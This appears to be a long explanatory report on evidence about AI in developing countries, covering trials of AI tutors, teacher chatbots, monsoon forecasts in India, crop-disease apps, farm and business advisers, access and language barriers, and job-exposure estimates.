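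The estimate of 0.26 SD is imprecise, with an uncertainty range of 0.03 to 0.49. Nearly all the gain came from grade 8, where pupils improved by about 0.35 SD, while grade 7 pupils with Gemini did slightly worse than those without it. An outside firm wrote and scored the tests without knowing which pupils had used Gemini, which gives some protection against bias in a company's trial of its own product.

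Pupils who started with better marks gained more in both Nigeria and Sierra Leone. In Nigeria, pupils from better-off homes also gained more, perhaps because many of the poorest had hardly used a computer before. An AI tutor can therefore raise average marks while leaving the weakest pupils further behind their classmates.

### Is the gain worth a year of school?

A gain of 0.26 SD would put a middle-ranked pupil ahead of about 60% of her year group. In a class of 40, she would move from 20th place to about 16th if nobody else improved. In Ghana, the difference was three more correct answers out of 35. These are worthwhile gains for a few months' work, but the researchers and companies involved have described them in much grander terms.

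Henkel and colleagues equate Rori's effect with an extra year of learning. De Simone and colleagues put the effect of the programme they studied at 1.5 to 2 years, and *Teaching with Gemini* gives 1.2 to 1.7 years for Sierra Leone. Google Cloud, on a page promoting its products, gives a higher Sierra Leonean figure of 1.8 to 2.5 years, based on the estimated effect of at least 12 hours' use.

The conversion divides the gain by the progress a typical pupil makes in a year:

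years of learning = gain in SD ÷ typical yearly progress in SD.

The Sierra Leonean figures equate a gain of 0.26 SD with about 1.2 to 1.7 years of progress, which implies that pupils normally improve by only 0.15 to 0.21 SD a year. A "year" here is the amount by which an average pupil in a developing country improves on a test in that time, not a year's worth of the syllabus. The slower pupils progress in ordinary schools, the larger a new programme's effect looks by this measure. In the Sierra Leonean comparison classes, measured progress over the trial was close to zero, so dividing by that would turn even a tiny gain into many years.

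The Nigerian claim of 1.5 to 2 years has a further weakness, because it matches the 0.31 SD gain on the full test, which included questions about AI that the comparison pupils had no lessons on. At the same rate of yearly progress, the English gain alone equals 1.1 to 1.6 years. De Simone and colleagues also compare the programme with a year in a high-performing school system, and by that standard it is worth at most 0.9 of a year. They estimate that it delivers the equivalent of 3.2 years of ordinary schooling per $100, which implies a cost of roughly $47 to $63 per pupil.

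They also predict that a full school year of the programme would raise scores by 1.2 to 2.2 SD, assuming that every session adds as much as the one before. The Ghanaian trial gives reason to doubt this. Its pupils used an AI tutor for far longer than the programme's pupils did, from February to August, and gained 0.36 SD, though in another subject and with a different tool. Walker, Fesler and colleagues reviewed 52 causal studies for a Stanford University project in November 2026 and found no evidence yet on whether such gains persist over the long term.

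### Comparison with trials elsewhere

The West African gains are somewhat larger than the average for AI in education. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, pooled 14 experiments and found an average gain of 0.19 SD (uncertainty range 0.08 to 0.29). For comparison, they cite a median of 0.10 SD across 747 randomised trials of all kinds of education programmes.

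Trials compare AI with different alternatives, and the choice of alternative matters as much in schools as in clinics. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025) compared a Google model with human tutors for 165 pupils at five British secondary schools. Pupils with the model did at least as well, although a human tutor checked each of its messages before sending it. Matching a human tutor is a harder test than the Nigerian programme faced, since that programme only had to beat no extra lessons. Walker and colleagues describe several studies in which AI tools did no better than ordinary study materials or online exercises. None of these studies took place in a low-income country, but they make it more likely that part of the gains in Ghana and Nigeria came from extra practice.

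### Assistants for teachers

Far less research measures how AI assistants for teachers affect pupils. Björkegren, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Could AI Leapfrog the Web?*, studied a chatbot that teachers in Sierra Leone can message on WhatsApp. The country has 42 pupils per primary teacher, and only 19% of the teachers they surveyed had a bachelor's degree. Over 17 months, 469 teachers and head teachers sent the chatbot 40,350 messages. Most asked about facts or concepts, and 11% asked for help with lesson plans or tests.

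In 2024, a thousand answers from the assistant cost 30 cents, while the mobile data needed to load a thousand web search results cost $2.41. When 25 teachers rated responses without knowing where they came from, they found inaccurate information in 10% of the AI answers and 31% of the search results.

The study had no comparison group and did not test pupils, so it measured no learning gain that could be attributed to AI or to extra teaching time. Large effects on pupils seem unlikely because most teachers used the chatbot so little. The typical teacher used it about one day a month, and only a quarter were still active in the seventeenth month. Even these figures exclude teachers who never sent a message after their training day.

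One trial that measured effects on pupils found some harm. Sungu, Lira and Duckworth, in *Generative AI Can Harm Teaching*, randomly gave an AI tool to some of the teachers in a chain of Turkish middle and high schools. Most used it to prepare lecture material, syllabuses and exercises. Their pupils' interest in and enjoyment of the subject fell by 0.11 SD, although nobody had told them their teachers were using AI. Average achievement did not change, FutureEd reports, but it fell among pupils whose teachers had the weakest results before the trial.

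AI is supposed to help those teachers most. Walker and colleagues note that teachers in the trial accepted the tool's material with little revision, and a weaker teacher may be less able to spot a poor exercise. The health workers in Kano had similar trouble telling good suggestions from bad ones. The Turkish result may not carry over to Sierra Leone, though, because a teacher there might use the chatbot's material in place of a missing textbook, whereas a Turkish teacher might use it in place of a good lesson of her own.

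The effect also depends on the task. Walker and colleagues cite an English study in which AI cut the time teachers spent preparing lessons without detectable loss of quality. IPA's *Can Artificial Intelligence Help Teachers Close Learning Gaps in Bogota?* describes a trial in 72 Colombian public schools designed to test whether AI lesson planning improves pupils' maths.

### When AI does the pupil's work

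Pupils' scores with AI help can differ greatly from their scores without it, as Bastani and colleagues found in an experiment with about 1,000 high school pupils in Türkiye. Over four maths sessions, one group practised with an ordinary chatbot that ran on GPT-4, another used a tutor version that withheld the answers and gave hints written by teachers, and a third practised without AI. All the pupils then took a test without AI.

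During practice, pupils scored 48% higher with the ordinary chatbot and 127% higher with the tutor version, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *OECD warns AI boosts grades but not lasting learning*. But in the test, which pupils took on their own, the chatbot group scored 17% lower than pupils who had practised without AI. The tutor group scored 0.18 SD higher than the chatbot group, which put them roughly level with the pupils who had practised without AI.

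An ordinary chatbot does not always reduce learning. Contractor and Reyes gave 211 students at an American college up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay about it. They let a randomly chosen group use AI. On a test taken without AI straight afterwards, that group scored 0.28 SD higher than the rest. A week later it was still 0.21 SD ahead, though that difference could be due to chance.

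Chat logs show that most students who used AI asked it to explain things, while 9% had it do the work for them, which may be why the results differ from Türkiye's. Essays by the 9% scored 1.5 standard deviations above those of students without AI, but this advantage was gone when they wrote another essay without help a week later. They were only a handful of students, and they chose how to use the chatbot, so they may have been less interested in the topic to begin with.

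Better evidence comes from experiments in which researchers gave everyone the same tool and randomly varied how they guided its use. Contractor and Reyes found six such experiments, and in four, pupils and students steered towards doing their own thinking scored 0.13 to 0.78 standard deviations higher in later tests. The methods ranged from withholding answers to making pupils take notes.

But giving students the answer sometimes works better than withholding it. Walker and colleagues describe a trial in which American college students learned more when the chatbot immediately gave them the correct answer and an explanation than when it began with encouragement and hints. A study of Chinese secondary pupils suggests that effort matters more, and that answers do most damage when they let pupils stop working. The harm from AI was concentrated among those who finished their homework fastest,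 and pupils who spent as long on it as classmates without AI did just as well in exams.

Teachers can discourage pupils from using AI mainly to get answers. In the Sierra Leonean trial, pupils had a teacher in the room and a lesson to follow. They were mainly looking for answers in a quarter of their exchanges with Gemini in the first week, but in only 5% over the whole trial. Weatherall (2026), in *Learners in the Age of AI*, warns that children in developing countries probably use AI outside school more than current data suggest, with little to protect their learning when no adult is guiding them.

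## Farming: forecasts, crop diagnosis and advice

Farm advisers are as scarce in many poor countries as doctors and trained teachers. According to the World Bank, international guidelines call for one adviser, or extension agent, for every 500 to 2,000 rural people, depending on the country. An agent may serve 5,000 to 10,000 farmers in Nigeria and about 5,000 in India. The advice also tends to be written for an average farm in an average season. AI could make it more specific by predicting when the rains will start in a particular area, identifying a disease from a photograph of a leaf, or answering a farmer's question about her own plot.

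### When a forecast is worth something

A forecast helps a farmer only if it reaches her before she makes a decision and changes what she decides. Suppose the first rains have fallen, and she can sow now or wait. Sowing now will earn $300 if the rain continues and nothing if a dry spell kills the seedlings. Waiting will earn $200 either way. From experience, she puts the chance of a dry spell at 30%. Sowing now would therefore earn 0.7 × $300 = $210 on average, slightly more than waiting, so she sows.

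Suppose she receives a forecast that puts the risk at 10% in half of all seasons and 50% in the other half. At 10% she sows, as she would have done anyway, so she gains nothing. At 50%, sowing is worth only $150, so she waits and is $50 better off on average. Because this happens in half of all seasons, the forecast is worth an average of $25 a year to her. If it only moved the risk between 28% and 32%, it would be worth nothing, because she sows whenever the risk is below one in three. It would also be worth nothing if it arrived the day after she sowed.

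Her neighbour might do better to ignore the same forecast. If losing his seed would leave his children hungry, he may prefer to wait even at 10%. *Designing probabilistic AI monsoon forecasts to inform agricultural decision-making* (Aitken, Masiwal and colleagues, 2026) argues for sending farmers probabilities instead of instructions, because a forecaster cannot tell which farmers have savings, irrigation or a job outside farming.

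A forecast also has to improve on what farmers already know. In one part of India, past records give a 9% chance that the monsoon will start in the week after 26 June, because in most years it has already begun by then. Aitken and colleagues calculate that the chance rises to 42% for a farmer who knows that it has not yet begun this year. Forecasters who compare their model with the 9% instead of the 42% will make it look far more useful than it is.

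### A monsoon forecast in Telangana

*Beliefs, forecasts, and investments* (Burlig, Jina and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence on the whole path from forecast to income. It reports a 2022 randomised trial in the Indian state of Telangana, covering about 1,240 households in 250 villages with little irrigation. The researchers offered farmers a forecast in 100 villages and insurance against a late monsoon in 50. Farmers in the remaining 100 villages got neither.

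A German climate institute made the forecast, using temperature and humidity in the months before the monsoon to predict its start. Its statistical method looks for "tipping points" in the climate and is not AI in the usual sense, so the trial shows what a good forecast can do for farmers but not what AI adds.

In May, the researchers told farmers that the monsoon would probably start between 11 and 19 June, pause until about 29 June and then settle in. They said the forecast had been right to within a week in 37 of the past 50 years. It was right again in 2022. A mid-June start is about average for Telangana. An earlier start usually means better harvests, especially of cotton, so the forecast was bad news for farmers who had expected early rain and good news for those who had expected it late.

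| Change compared with similar farmers without the forecast | Had expected early rain | Had expected late rain |
|---|---|---|
| Land cultivated | −22% | +21%* |
| Share growing a cash crop | +2 percentage points* | +17 percentage points |
| Spending on seed, fertiliser, labour and other inputs | −9%* | +31% |
| Farm profit | −$401* | −$65* |

\* Could be due to chance.

Farmers evidently understood the forecast and acted on it, but it did not measurably raise their profits. Overall, average profit was $213 lower with the forecast than without it, compared with a typical profit of $971, and the difference could be due to chance. Floods in July had ruined many crops, and farmers who had planted more had more to lose. Among households that reported no flood losses, those who had expected late rain harvested 57% more with the forecast. Their profits were about $500 higher, but the estimate is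 too imprecise to rule out no gain. The researchers had not planned to analyse these households separately, which makes the result less reliable.

Food consumption per person was 7% higher in households offered the forecast, the trial's most encouraging finding about living standards. But the result is no longer statistically significant after adjusting for the greater chance of a fluke when testing five measures of well-being. It is also unclear how households paid for the extra food, since neither farm profits nor earnings from other businesses rose measurably.

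One season's profit can understate a forecast's value. A farmer who responds to a forecast by buying drought-tolerant seed may harvest less in a wet year and still have been right to protect herself. Aitken and colleagues therefore propose judging forecasts by whether farmers change their decisions, a test the Telangana forecast easily passes. But changed decisions are a sign of benefit only if the forecast's probabilities are sound and farmers understand them. Changed decisions also aren't measured in money, so they can't be directly compared with the wages that other people may lose to AI.

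### India's AI forecasts in 2025 and 2026

In 2025, India's agriculture ministry sent about 38 million farmers in 13 states weekly text messages with AI-based forecasts of when the monsoon would start. The forecasters combined two AI weather models with a statistical model based on 124 years of rain-gauge records. One of the AI models was Google's NeuralGCM, which Graham and Hoyer (2025), in *How AI is helping 38 million farmers with advance weather predictions*, describe as a mixture of traditional physics and machine learning.

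The AI models were not good enough by themselves. *Decision-oriented benchmarking to transform AI weather forecast access* (Masiwal, Aitken and colleagues, 2026) tested six of them on past monsoons. In central India, most models predicted the monsoon's start about two days more accurately than the historical average when forecasting up to 15 days ahead. At 16 to 30 days, most were no better than the average. Aitken and colleagues used a stricter baseline, which was what a farmer would expect if she knew the usual dates and could see that the rain had not yet come. Beyond one week, the AI models alone did not reliably beat this baseline, but the combined forecast did up to four weeks ahead. Its advantage was modest, with an error score about 15% lower for the coming week and a smaller gain after that.

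The 2025 season was a good test because it was unusual. The monsoon reached mainland India on 24 May, eight days early, then stalled for more than two weeks. Both AI models predicted this pause, which could have killed the seedlings of farmers who sowed when the early rain came. The messages still came too late for some farmers, because in seven of the 28 forecast areas, each roughly 200 kilometres across, the growing-season rains had started before the first message went out.

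Far less is known about what farmers did with the forecasts. More than 38 million farmers were sent them, though Digital Watch's *AI forecasts help millions of Indian farmers* reports that this many "used" them. India's Press Information Bureau reports that 31–52% of surveyed farmers adjusted their sowing or land preparation. But farmers adjust their sowing to the rain every year, and without a comparison group it is impossible to tell how many would have made these changes anyway. PxD, a non-profit that helped to run the programme, also conducted follow-up surveys. Its *Monsoon Onset Forecast Dissemination to Farmers in India* reports that the surveys in Odisha state deliberately included more farmers who had listened to forecast calls the year before. These farmers are probably more willing than most to act on a forecast.

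PxD randomised one feature of the programme, a voice call. Farmers in 57 sub-districts of Odisha got the call as well as text messages, while those in 61 others got only the texts. This comparison can measure the effect of adding a call, but not the effect of the forecast itself, because both groups received it. Digital Watch also repeats a claim that accurate early forecasts can nearly double farmers' annual income, but nothing in the Telangana trial supports a gain of that size.

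In May 2026 the India Meteorological Department launched an AI forecasting system. It was to issue forecasts every Wednesday during the monsoon season, up to four weeks ahead, for more than 3,000 sub-districts in 16 states, according to Business Today's *Now, get AI-enabled weather forecast from IMD*. No one has yet published an evaluation of its accuracy or its effect on farmers. The department's separate forecast for Kerala, at the southern tip of India, predicted rain by 26 May, but the monsoon arrived on 4 June, according to *When the rains miss 'Ashar'* (Saha, Prasanna and Ravikanth, 2026).

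Low-income countries may gain more from such forecasts than India does. Masiwal and colleagues cite research showing that next-day forecasts in some low-income countries have been less accurate than week-ahead forecasts in rich ones. Traditional models need supercomputers, whereas NeuralGCM can run on a laptop. Few poor countries have rain records as long as India's, but Aitken and colleagues found that their combined forecast lost little accuracy with fewer years of data. They tried this only with Indian data, so it still needs testing in East Africa or the Sahel.

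### Diagnosing crop disease by phone

A discoloured leaf is easier to show in a picture than to describe in a text message. Nuru, an app from the PlantVillage project at Pennsylvania State University, identifies cassava diseases through a phone's camera and needs no internet connection. In 2020 Mrisho and colleagues compared it with extension officers and farmers inspecting cassava plants in East Africa. From a single leaf, the app was right about 65% of the time, compared with 40–58% for the officers and 18–31% for the farmers. Checking six leaves per plant raised the app's accuracy to 74–88%.

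The app is therefore most useful to farmers who have no officer to ask. But no spray cures cassava's main viral diseases, so farmers have to pull up the infected plants, then find and buy healthy cuttings to replant. The comparison didn't measure harvests, so it can't show how much more cassava farmers grow with the app.

### Advice by message and chatbot

Trials of phone advice from before chatbots provide a benchmark. Fabregas, Kremer and Schilbach pooled such trials from sub-Saharan Africa and India in 2019 and found that the advice raised yields by about 4% and the odds of using recommended inputs by 22%. Newer services report much larger numbers, but often for different outcomes.

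| Service | Reported result | Compared with |
|---|---|---|
| Ama Krushi, Odisha | Larger harvests and less severe crop loss | A randomised comparison group |
| Virtual Agronomist, seven African countries | Yields 1.4 to 1.9 times as high | Neighbours who did not use it |
| NextGen Agroadvisory, Ethiopia | Wheat yields 38% higher | Standard fertiliser advice |
| Farmer.Chat, four countries | More than 300,000 questions answered by 2024 | No comparison |
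| Kisan e-Mitra, India | More than 9.3 million questions answered by December 2025 | No comparison |

Farmers who used Virtual Agronomist, an AI chatbot, had large yield gains, the highest being "up to 70%" among sunflower growers in Tanzania. The chatbot may not have caused these gains, because farmers chose whether to use it, and the World Bank warns that those who did may have been better managers or had more access to fertiliser to begin with. An "up to" figure also gives the best result, not the typical one, which applies equally to the claim that digital advice can raise yields by "up to 66%".

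Question counts show that farmers are willing to try a chatbot, but not that they harvest more. Kisan e-Mitra answers questions about a government income-support scheme and does not give farming advice. Farmer.Chat, from the non-profit Digital Green, advises on crops. Its developers reported more than 15,000 users, who asked about 20 questions each on average. They also reported gains in trust and better farming practices, but did not measure yields against a comparison group.

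Ama Krushi has the strongest evidence, though it began in 2018 as a phone service and added AI later, so its results cannot be credited to AI. It also shows why cheap advice can be excellent value and still change little for each farmer. The World Bank puts the cost of such a service at as little as $0.15 per farmer a year and its benefits at 9 to 15 times its cost. Multiplying the two gives

benefit per farmer = $0.15 × 9 to $0.15 × 15 = $1.35 to $2.25 a year.

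If each farmer received 30 messages a year, a message would cost half a cent and bring 4.5 to 7.5 cents in benefits. For the 7 million farmers the service now reaches, spending about $1 million would bring $9 million to $16 million in benefits. Few governments have better uses for the money. Yet the average gain would be only about 0.1–0.2% of the typical Telangana farmer's profit of $971. Gains would differ between farmers. If only one in ten acted on the advice, each of them would gain $13.50 to $22.50.

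A chatbot may cost more than these messages. The World Bank expects generative AI to cut costs further, but its figure is less than $1 per conversation, whereas Ama Krushi costs 15 cents a year. At five cents a question, 20 questions would cost $1 per farmer. That is far below the $30 to $35 a year for visits from an extension officer, but the chatbot's advice would have to be considerably better than a recorded message to justify the extra expense.

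Language models sometimes give false answers in a confident tone, and a wrong pesticide dose can poison a family or ruin its crop. Advice that suits Kenya's Rift Valley may do harm on the plains of Bihar. Developers can have chatbots draw their answers from vetted local documents and pass risky questions to an agronomist. But these chatbots were built because agronomists are scarce, and the more questions they pass on, the more they depend on those agronomists.

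### Why good advice goes unused

Farmers have reason to be wary of messages from strangers. In Telangana, fewer than 10% had been getting information about the season from the government or extension officers, and most relied on other farmers. The researchers delivered the forecast with a crop institute that had worked in the area for decades, yet the forecast shifted the average farmer's expected monsoon start date by only about three days. Farmers came to trust the forecast more over the season as it proved right. A badly wrong forecast in a programme's first year could presumably reduce their trust.

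Acting on advice also takes money at the time of year when farmers have the least. Farmers in Telangana who expanded after good news from a forecast spent about $440 more on inputs, and the average household there owed roughly $1,000 more than it had saved. Farmers who cannot borrow may believe a forecast and still not change what they plant.

Other farmers can find the money but cannot afford to lose it. In the insurance part of the Telangana trial, farmers got no forecast but were promised up to $190 if the monsoon came very late. Those who had expected early or average rain invested significantly more in their farms. Fear of a bad year had been holding them back, and a chatbot cannot remove that fear. Farmers who expected late rain responded to the forecast but not to the insurance, so insurance and information may work better together than either does alone.

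Finally, the inputs have to be available. A warning of a dry spell is most useful to a farmer who can irrigate or buy a faster-ripening variety. Saha and colleagues describe limited irrigation and weak local advice as threats to India's rain-fed crops in 2026. A farmer whose only shop sells one kind of seed can still use a forecast to choose her sowing date, but she can't switch to a different crop.

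## Who can use the tools, and who gains from them

The organisers of most trials in clinics and schools supplied what the tools needed. In Sierra Leone, for example, a monitor at each school charged the tablets and fixed faults. Outside a trial, a farmer or shopkeeper needs her own power, phone and usually a connection, as well as a tool that works in her language. She also has to be able to read, unless the tool speaks. She then has to judge whether the answer is right and find the means to act on it. She gains little from the tool if any of these is missing.

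### Power, phones and connections

The World Bank reports that less than half of the population in low-income countries has electricity and only about a quarter has internet access. Mobile phones are more common. In 2024, 63% of adults in these countries owned one, compared with 95% in upper-middle-income and high-income countries. Fewer owned a smartphone, which typically costs about 60% of a month's income in a low-income country and 4% in a high-income one. Across low- and middle-income countries, women are 13% less likely than men to own a smartphone.

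Cost and other obstacles now keep far more people offline than a lack of coverage does. Of the 3.4 billion people worldwide without mobile internet, about 3.1 billion live within reach of a signal. Lack of electricity is harder to fix. In many developing countries, state utilities must sell power to rural households below the market price, and governments are often late in refunding the difference. Each extra unit sold adds to the utilities' losses, so the utilities limit connections and hours of supply.

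In 2024, 32% of rural schools in sub-Saharan Africa had no regular electricity and 68% had no consistent internet. An online tutor could therefore work reliably in at most 32% of these schools, while an offline one could work in up to 68%. Reading would still be a problem, because 89% of the region's ten-year-olds cannot understand a simple text.

### What "small AI" can and cannot do

The World Bank uses the term "small AI" for tools designed to work where power, connections and devices are scarce. Some run a small model on the phone. Others let people use a basic phone to reach a large model in a data centre.

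| How people reach the tool | What they need | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Voice call | Any phone and a signal | The software must understand local speech, and callers cannot send a picture |
| Text message | Any phone and a signal | Users must be able to read and write |
| Offline app | A smartphone, but no signal | The model is less capable |

Ask Viamo Anything answers spoken questions over an ordinary phone call. Software turns the caller's speech into text, a large language model writes an answer, and the software reads it aloud. Callers do not need an internet connection or the ability to read.

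An offline app works without a signal but needs the more expensive kind of phone. The World Bank's rule of thumb is that a phone or laptop can run a model with up to 10 billion parameters, the internal numbers that store what a model has learned. A model with more than 100 billion needs a data centre and a constant connection. In 2022, the smallest model about as capable as the first ChatGPT had 540 billion parameters. By 2024, the smallest such model had 3.8 billion, few enough for a phone.

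Small models still perform worse than large ones on complex or unfamiliar questions. This may not matter for a narrow task. One small model with specialised training beat a far larger one at detecting hate speech on Nigerian Twitter. It matters much more when a mother describes her baby's symptoms in her own words. Even a tool that is cheap to run can fail to repay the cost of building it if its users are too poor to pay, so the World Bank expects some useful tools to need public support.

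### How many people use AI

By April 2025, nearly 25% of internet users in high-income countries had adopted ChatGPT, according to the World Bank. The share was 5.8% in upper-middle-income countries, 4.7% in lower-middle-income countries and 0.7% in low-income countries. Only about a quarter of people in low-income countries are online, so fewer than two in every thousand people there had adopted it.

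These estimates come from website traffic, a rough guide to the number of users. They count internet addresses, so a person who opens ChatGPT on a phone, a laptop and an office computer may be counted three times. This probably inflates the figures most in rich countries. Mobile operators often route many customers through one address, which could hide users in places where people go online mainly by phone. The data also greatly undercount traffic from China, which lowers the upper-middle-income figure, and they miss farmers who reach a chatbot through WhatsApp or a voice call. The true gap may well be smaller than the reported 36 to 1, but these flaws are unlikely to account for all of it.

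Differences in people's work also can't explain the whole gap, because exposure to generative AI is only about three times as high in high-income countries as in low-income ones.

By contrast, around 20% of respondents to a United Nations survey said they used AI, whether their country ranked high or low on income, health and schooling (Conceição, 2025, *Are we ready to meet the expectations of AI for development?*). The survey asked about AI in general, which covers much more than ChatGPT's website. It may also have reached too few people without phones or schooling, which would inflate the figures most in the poorest countries. About two-thirds of respondents outside the most developed countries expected to use AI for education, health or work within a year, which suggests strong demand but doesn't show that they went on to use it.

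More recent figures suggest that poorer countries are falling further behind. Daepp and Slaughter (2026), in *How Early Adopters Used Generative AI Worldwide*, cite Microsoft research showing that AI adoption grew twice as fast in the Global North (broadly, the richer countries) as in the Global South in the second half of 2025.

### What people ask, and in which language

Daepp and Slaughter analysed 686,722 conversations that 54,841 people had with Microsoft's free Bing Copilot chatbot between April and September 2024. Schoolwork was the most common use in most countries, and it tended to make up a larger share of use in poorer ones. Paid work also made up a somewhat larger share in poorer countries, and leisure a smaller one. This is encouraging, because early studies of the internet found that less advantaged people used it more for entertainment.

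The study included only people with at least five conversations, who in a low-income country in 2024 were probably a small, unusually well-connected group. Its "schooling" category covers anything that resembles an assignment, so it includes both pupils who ask for an explanation of fractions and pupils who copy the answer. As the Turkish experiment showed, these pupils may learn very different amounts.

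People in Asian and African countries used English with the chatbot far more than the number of English speakers there would suggest, especially where it handled local languages badly. Models learn mainly from text on the internet, where English dominates. The World Bank cites tests in which models' accuracy was about 45 percentage points lower in 16 African languages than in English and French. ChatGPT recognised 10–20% of sentences in Hausa, which 94 million people in Nigeria speak. Newer models may do better.

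How well AI tools work in a language depends more on the amount of digital text than on the number of speakers. They work well in Finnish and Swedish but not in Hausa and Swahili, which have many more speakers. Dialects also reduce accuracy, even in widely used languages. When researchers replaced one key word in formal Arabic sentences with its Egyptian equivalent, a leading model's accuracy fell from 94% to about 65%.

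Educated people can switch to English and get better answers, but a farmer who speaks only Hausa cannot. The farmer is also less likely to have another source of expert advice, so poor language support can exclude the people whom optimists expect to gain most.

Collecting more data need not be expensive. In Malawi, a partnership signed 15 agreements with media companies and government agencies to use their recordings and texts. This increased the supply of good-quality Chichewa audio from about 35 hours to more than 10,000. The preliminary cost estimate was under $10 an hour, or roughly $100,000 for 10,000 hours. Developers still have to turn the recordings into a working tool.

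### Which businesses use AI

In a 2026 World Bank survey, an average of 20% of firms in India, Jordan, Kenya, Mexico, Nigeria and Thailand had recently used a chatbot, compared with 34% in the United States. The gap was smaller among firms with 5 to 19 workers (17% against 24%) than among larger firms (27% against 51%). Only 10% of firms in the six countries used AI for more demanding purposes, such as automating a process or having it carry out tasks independently, compared with 24% in the United States.

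A firm doesn't need to be very modern to start using AI. In Nigeria, 21% of firms that kept their records mainly by hand used AI in some form, mostly chatbots on phones. But the survey covered only formal firms with at least five workers, and none of its six countries is low-income. It therefore provides little evidence about market traders or women who sew at home.

### A business adviser in Kenya

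Even people who have a phone, a connection and good English may not benefit from AI's advice. In *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, Otis, Clarke and colleagues (2024) studied 640 people in Kenya who owned small businesses such as farms, food stalls and clothes shops. They gave half of the owners, chosen at random, a GPT-4 adviser on WhatsApp. It answered each question with three to five cheap, practical suggestions, and the owner could type a number to learn more about one.

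The other half received links to business training guides. Almost nobody mentioned using the guides, so the trial in effect compared AI advice with no advice. The researchers asked owners about revenue and profit three times before the adviser became available and four times over the following two months, ending in November 2023.

The participants were not typical of Kenya's self-employed. The researchers recruited them through Facebook advertisements, which did not mention AI. The median owner was 26, had a college degree and had been in business for a year. More than a third already used ChatGPT every week.

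On average, the adviser made no detectable difference to revenue and profit. The estimated gain was 0.05 standard deviations, with an uncertainty range from a loss of 0.06 to a gain of 0.16. The results differed between businesses that started above and below the median, a comparison the researchers had planned in advance. According to the final version, *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, the weaker businesses did nearly 10% worse with the adviser than without it, while the stronger ones may have done over 15% better.

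The evidence for the loss is stronger than the evidence for the gain. When Otis and colleagues adjust for the number of comparisons they made, in their online appendix, only the loss remains statistically significant. Columbia Business School wrote in a summary that stronger businesses "reported gains of more than 15%", which is more certain than the evidence allows.

Owners of weaker and stronger businesses asked similar questions and got similar advice, but they acted on different parts of it. Among weaker businesses, about 41% of owners without the adviser reported offering discounts or advertising, and the share was 12 percentage points higher among owners with it. Owners of stronger businesses tended to make changes specific to their business, such as stocking a new car-wash detergent or finding another source of power for blackouts.

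A discount can easily reduce profits. If a kiosk buys soap for 80 shillings and sells it for 100, a 10% price cut halves the profit on each bar, so the owner must sell twice as many bars to earn the same profit. But discounts and advertising cannot be the whole explanation, because about 55% of stronger businesses without the adviser reported them too. Perhaps those owners knew better when a discount would pay. The explanation also comes from an exploratory analysis of owners' descriptions of what they had changed, so it is less certain than the measured loss.

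The result matters for the optimistic argument because many people in poor countries run small businesses. If the pattern holds elsewhere, AI advice could help owners who are already doing well and hurt those who are struggling. But two months is a short time, and AI models have improved a great deal since 2023. A better model might make fewer bad suggestions, though owners would still have to choose which ones to follow.

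### When AI narrows the gap

An experiment in Argentina, a much richer country than Kenya, found that AI helped less educated people most. In *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?*, Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues (2026) asked 1,174 adults to answer an email from an imaginary boss. Participants had to work out from several documents what was going wrong in a business, then propose a solution. A randomly chosen group could use an assistant that ran on GPT-4.1.

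Without AI, more educated people scored 0.548 SD higher than less educated people. AI raised the scores of the less educated by 1.242 SD and those of the more educated by 0.834 SD, so

remaining gap = 0.548 + 0.834 − 1.242 = 0.14 SD.

AI had closed about three-quarters of the gap between less and more educated people. The less educated also kept a little of their gain when they answered follow-up questions without AI. Those who had used it earlier scored 0.17 standard deviations higher than less educated people who had not, but still 0.20 standard deviations lower than more educated people who had used it.

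The two studies can both be right because they measured different things. In Argentina, the documents contained everything participants needed and the written answer was the finished product, so the assistant could do much of the reasoning and writing that less educated people found hard. In Kenya, the AI adviser had only the information the owner gave it, and advice that looked good could still fail with real customers. Otis and colleagues suggest that AI advice varies more in quality on open-ended problems than on well-defined tasks, so more depends on the user's judgement.

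The studies also compared different groups. The Kenyan study compared stronger and weaker businesses, and most of the owners had been to college. The Argentine study compared education levels, but even its less educated group had finished secondary school and worked on computers in Spanish, a language that models handle well. Neither study shows how AI would affect a trader who left school at age ten.

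AI may narrow gaps in routine written work but widen them in farming or running a shop, where people have to decide which advice suits their circumstances. Few people in low-income countries have the office jobs where most of this written work is done.

Guidance might help weaker users. In *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide* (Anand and Idan, 2026), people taught themselves a technical subject with either a language model or traditional materials. AI raised average performance, but people who were less skilled at working with it gained little or did worse. Giving people maps of how the subject's main concepts fit together made results less unequal. A business adviser could offer similar guidance by asking an owner about her costs before suggesting a discount, but only another trial could show whether that would prevent the losses seen in Kenya.

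## How many jobs inside poorer countries AI could take over or assist

AI may narrow the gaps between people who do routine written work, but employers may also need fewer of them. Optimists who expect poor countries to lose few jobs this way rely mainly on exposure estimates, which measure only what AI could do. Fewer studies check whether employers have cut their hiring.

### How to build an exposure estimate

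Researchers list the tasks in each occupation, score each task by how well AI could do it, and combine the results into a score for the occupation. They then use labour surveys to count the people in each occupation. The World Bank's *AI’s impact on jobs may be smaller in developing countries* puts roofers near the bottom of a ranking by this kind of score and payroll clerks near the top.

Suppose an economy has only three occupations, each with four tasks that take equal time. Each task gets a score from 0, meaning AI is no help with it, to 1, meaning AI could do it alone.

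| Occupation | Task scores | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Payroll clerk | Entering hours 0.8, calculating pay 0.7, answering queries 0.7, checking records 0.6 | 0.7 |
| Office manager | Writing reports 0.8, planning schedules 0.6, training staff 0.1, settling disputes 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Farmer | Keeping accounts 0.4, ploughing 0, weeding 0, harvesting 0 | 0.1 |

The spread of the scores matters as well as the average. AI could do a large part of each of the clerk's tasks, so an employer might not need her. It could write most of the office manager's reports but could not settle a quarrel between two employees, so the employer would still need a manager. The clerk's job could therefore be automated and the manager's augmented, while the farmer's is hardly exposed.

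Now take two invented countries, Arland and Borland, where these occupations have exactly the same scores.

| Country | Clerks | Office managers | Farmers | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arland | 20% of jobs | 30% | 50% | 0.31 |
| Borland | 5% of jobs | 15% | 80% | 0.175 |

Borland's average comes from multiplying each occupation's share of jobs by its score:

0.05 × 0.7 + 0.15 × 0.4 + 0.80 × 0.1 = 0.175.

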